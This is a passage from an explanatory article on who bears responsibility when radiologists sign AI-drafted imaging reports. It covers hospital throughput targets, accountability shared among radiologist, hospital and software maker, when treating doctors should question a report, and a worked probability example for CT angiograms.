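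Hospitals largely control how much time radiologists have to check each image. At the average speeds measured at Northwestern, a radiologist could read about 180 X-rays in eight uninterrupted hours with AI drafts, compared with about 152 without them. If a hospital made 180 the daily target, a radiologist who searched each image as slowly as before would end the day about 28 X-rays short. If she sped up to meet the target and missed a nodule, the report would carry her name but would not mention the target.

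When a radiologist signs a report, the AI's maker and the hospital may also expect the radiologist to take the blame for any error, which leaves them little reason to pay for a better test. The maker can describe every output as advice for a doctor to verify, and the hospital can answer each complaint by reminding its staff to check carefully.

### The case for one accountable radiologist

Removing the radiologist's signature would leave the patient worse off. Each of the four parties involved could blame the other three, and the patient might need access to the software's records to find out whom to ask. When one named radiologist signs the report, the treating doctor knows whom to call, and the radiologist can explain the report, correct it and tell the treating doctor about the correction.

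Making a named radiologist responsible for a report gives that radiologist a reason to check an AI draft carefully rather than approve it after a glance. Senior radiologists already take on this responsibility when they sign residents' reports. They can't repeat every step, but they can send a report back, and over time they learn which residents need closer supervision.

A radiologist who is responsible for the AI readings she signs needs to be free to ignore the tool, slow down, and leave out a measurement she can't verify. A senior radiologist needs similar freedom with a resident's report. If she could neither reject the report nor take longer over it, she would be a poor safeguard, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible for every mistake in it.

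A radiologist can be answerable for a report without paying for every error in it. The radiologist can still explain and correct the report, while the hospital pays if its targets left too little time and the maker pays if its software was defective. The NHS already partly separates these two responsibilities. This arrangement needs good records, because if a hospital deletes the AI result, the patient may be unable to show that the software contributed to the error, and the radiologist will face the claim by default.

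### What a treating doctor can be expected to question

A neurologist can't sensibly recheck every scan, so it is fairer to expect her to notice when a report conflicts with something she knows but the radiologist may not.

| The report | What the treating doctor knows | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the left lung | Breathing sounds are faint on the right | Call the radiologist before draining it |
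| Effusion "larger than on the previous X-ray" | The patient has never had an X-ray before | Ask for a correction and a fresh look at the image |
| The hippocampus has shrunk by 5% in a year | The two reports name different software | Ask whether the volumes can be compared |
| No blocked artery | The patient suddenly can't speak or move one arm | Ask a specialist to look at the scan now |
| No mention of a lung nodule | Nothing that suggests one | None |

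In the case in the last row, nobody can fairly blame the treating doctor for not asking about a nodule she had no reason to suspect.

How strongly a neurologist should doubt a report depends on how likely the disease was before the scan. Suppose that reports on CT angiograms detect 90% of blocked large arteries and correctly clear 95% of patients without one. If she put the chance of a blockage at 5% before the scan, a negative report lowers it to about 0.6%. If she put it at 70% because of the patient's symptoms, the same report still leaves a chance of about 20%. A phone call to the radiologist takes a few minutes and is clearly worth making for the second patient.

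The mock jurors' case is harder. The treating doctor gave a clot-dissolving drug to a patient who had a brain bleed. A bleed and a clot can cause the same symptoms, so the doctor had ordered a CT to tell them apart. Nothing in the examination contradicted the report, and waiting would have harmed a patient who did have a clot. The patient in the scenario sued only the radiologist, which seems fair to the treating doctor on these facts.

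The case would be different if the AI's warning had also reached the treating doctor's phone. She would then have had a flag for bleeding and a report of no bleeding for the same patient, minutes before giving a drug that could kill him if he was bleeding. She would only have needed to call the radiologist and ask whether he had seen the flag and, if so, why he had rejected it, without deciding for herself which was correct.
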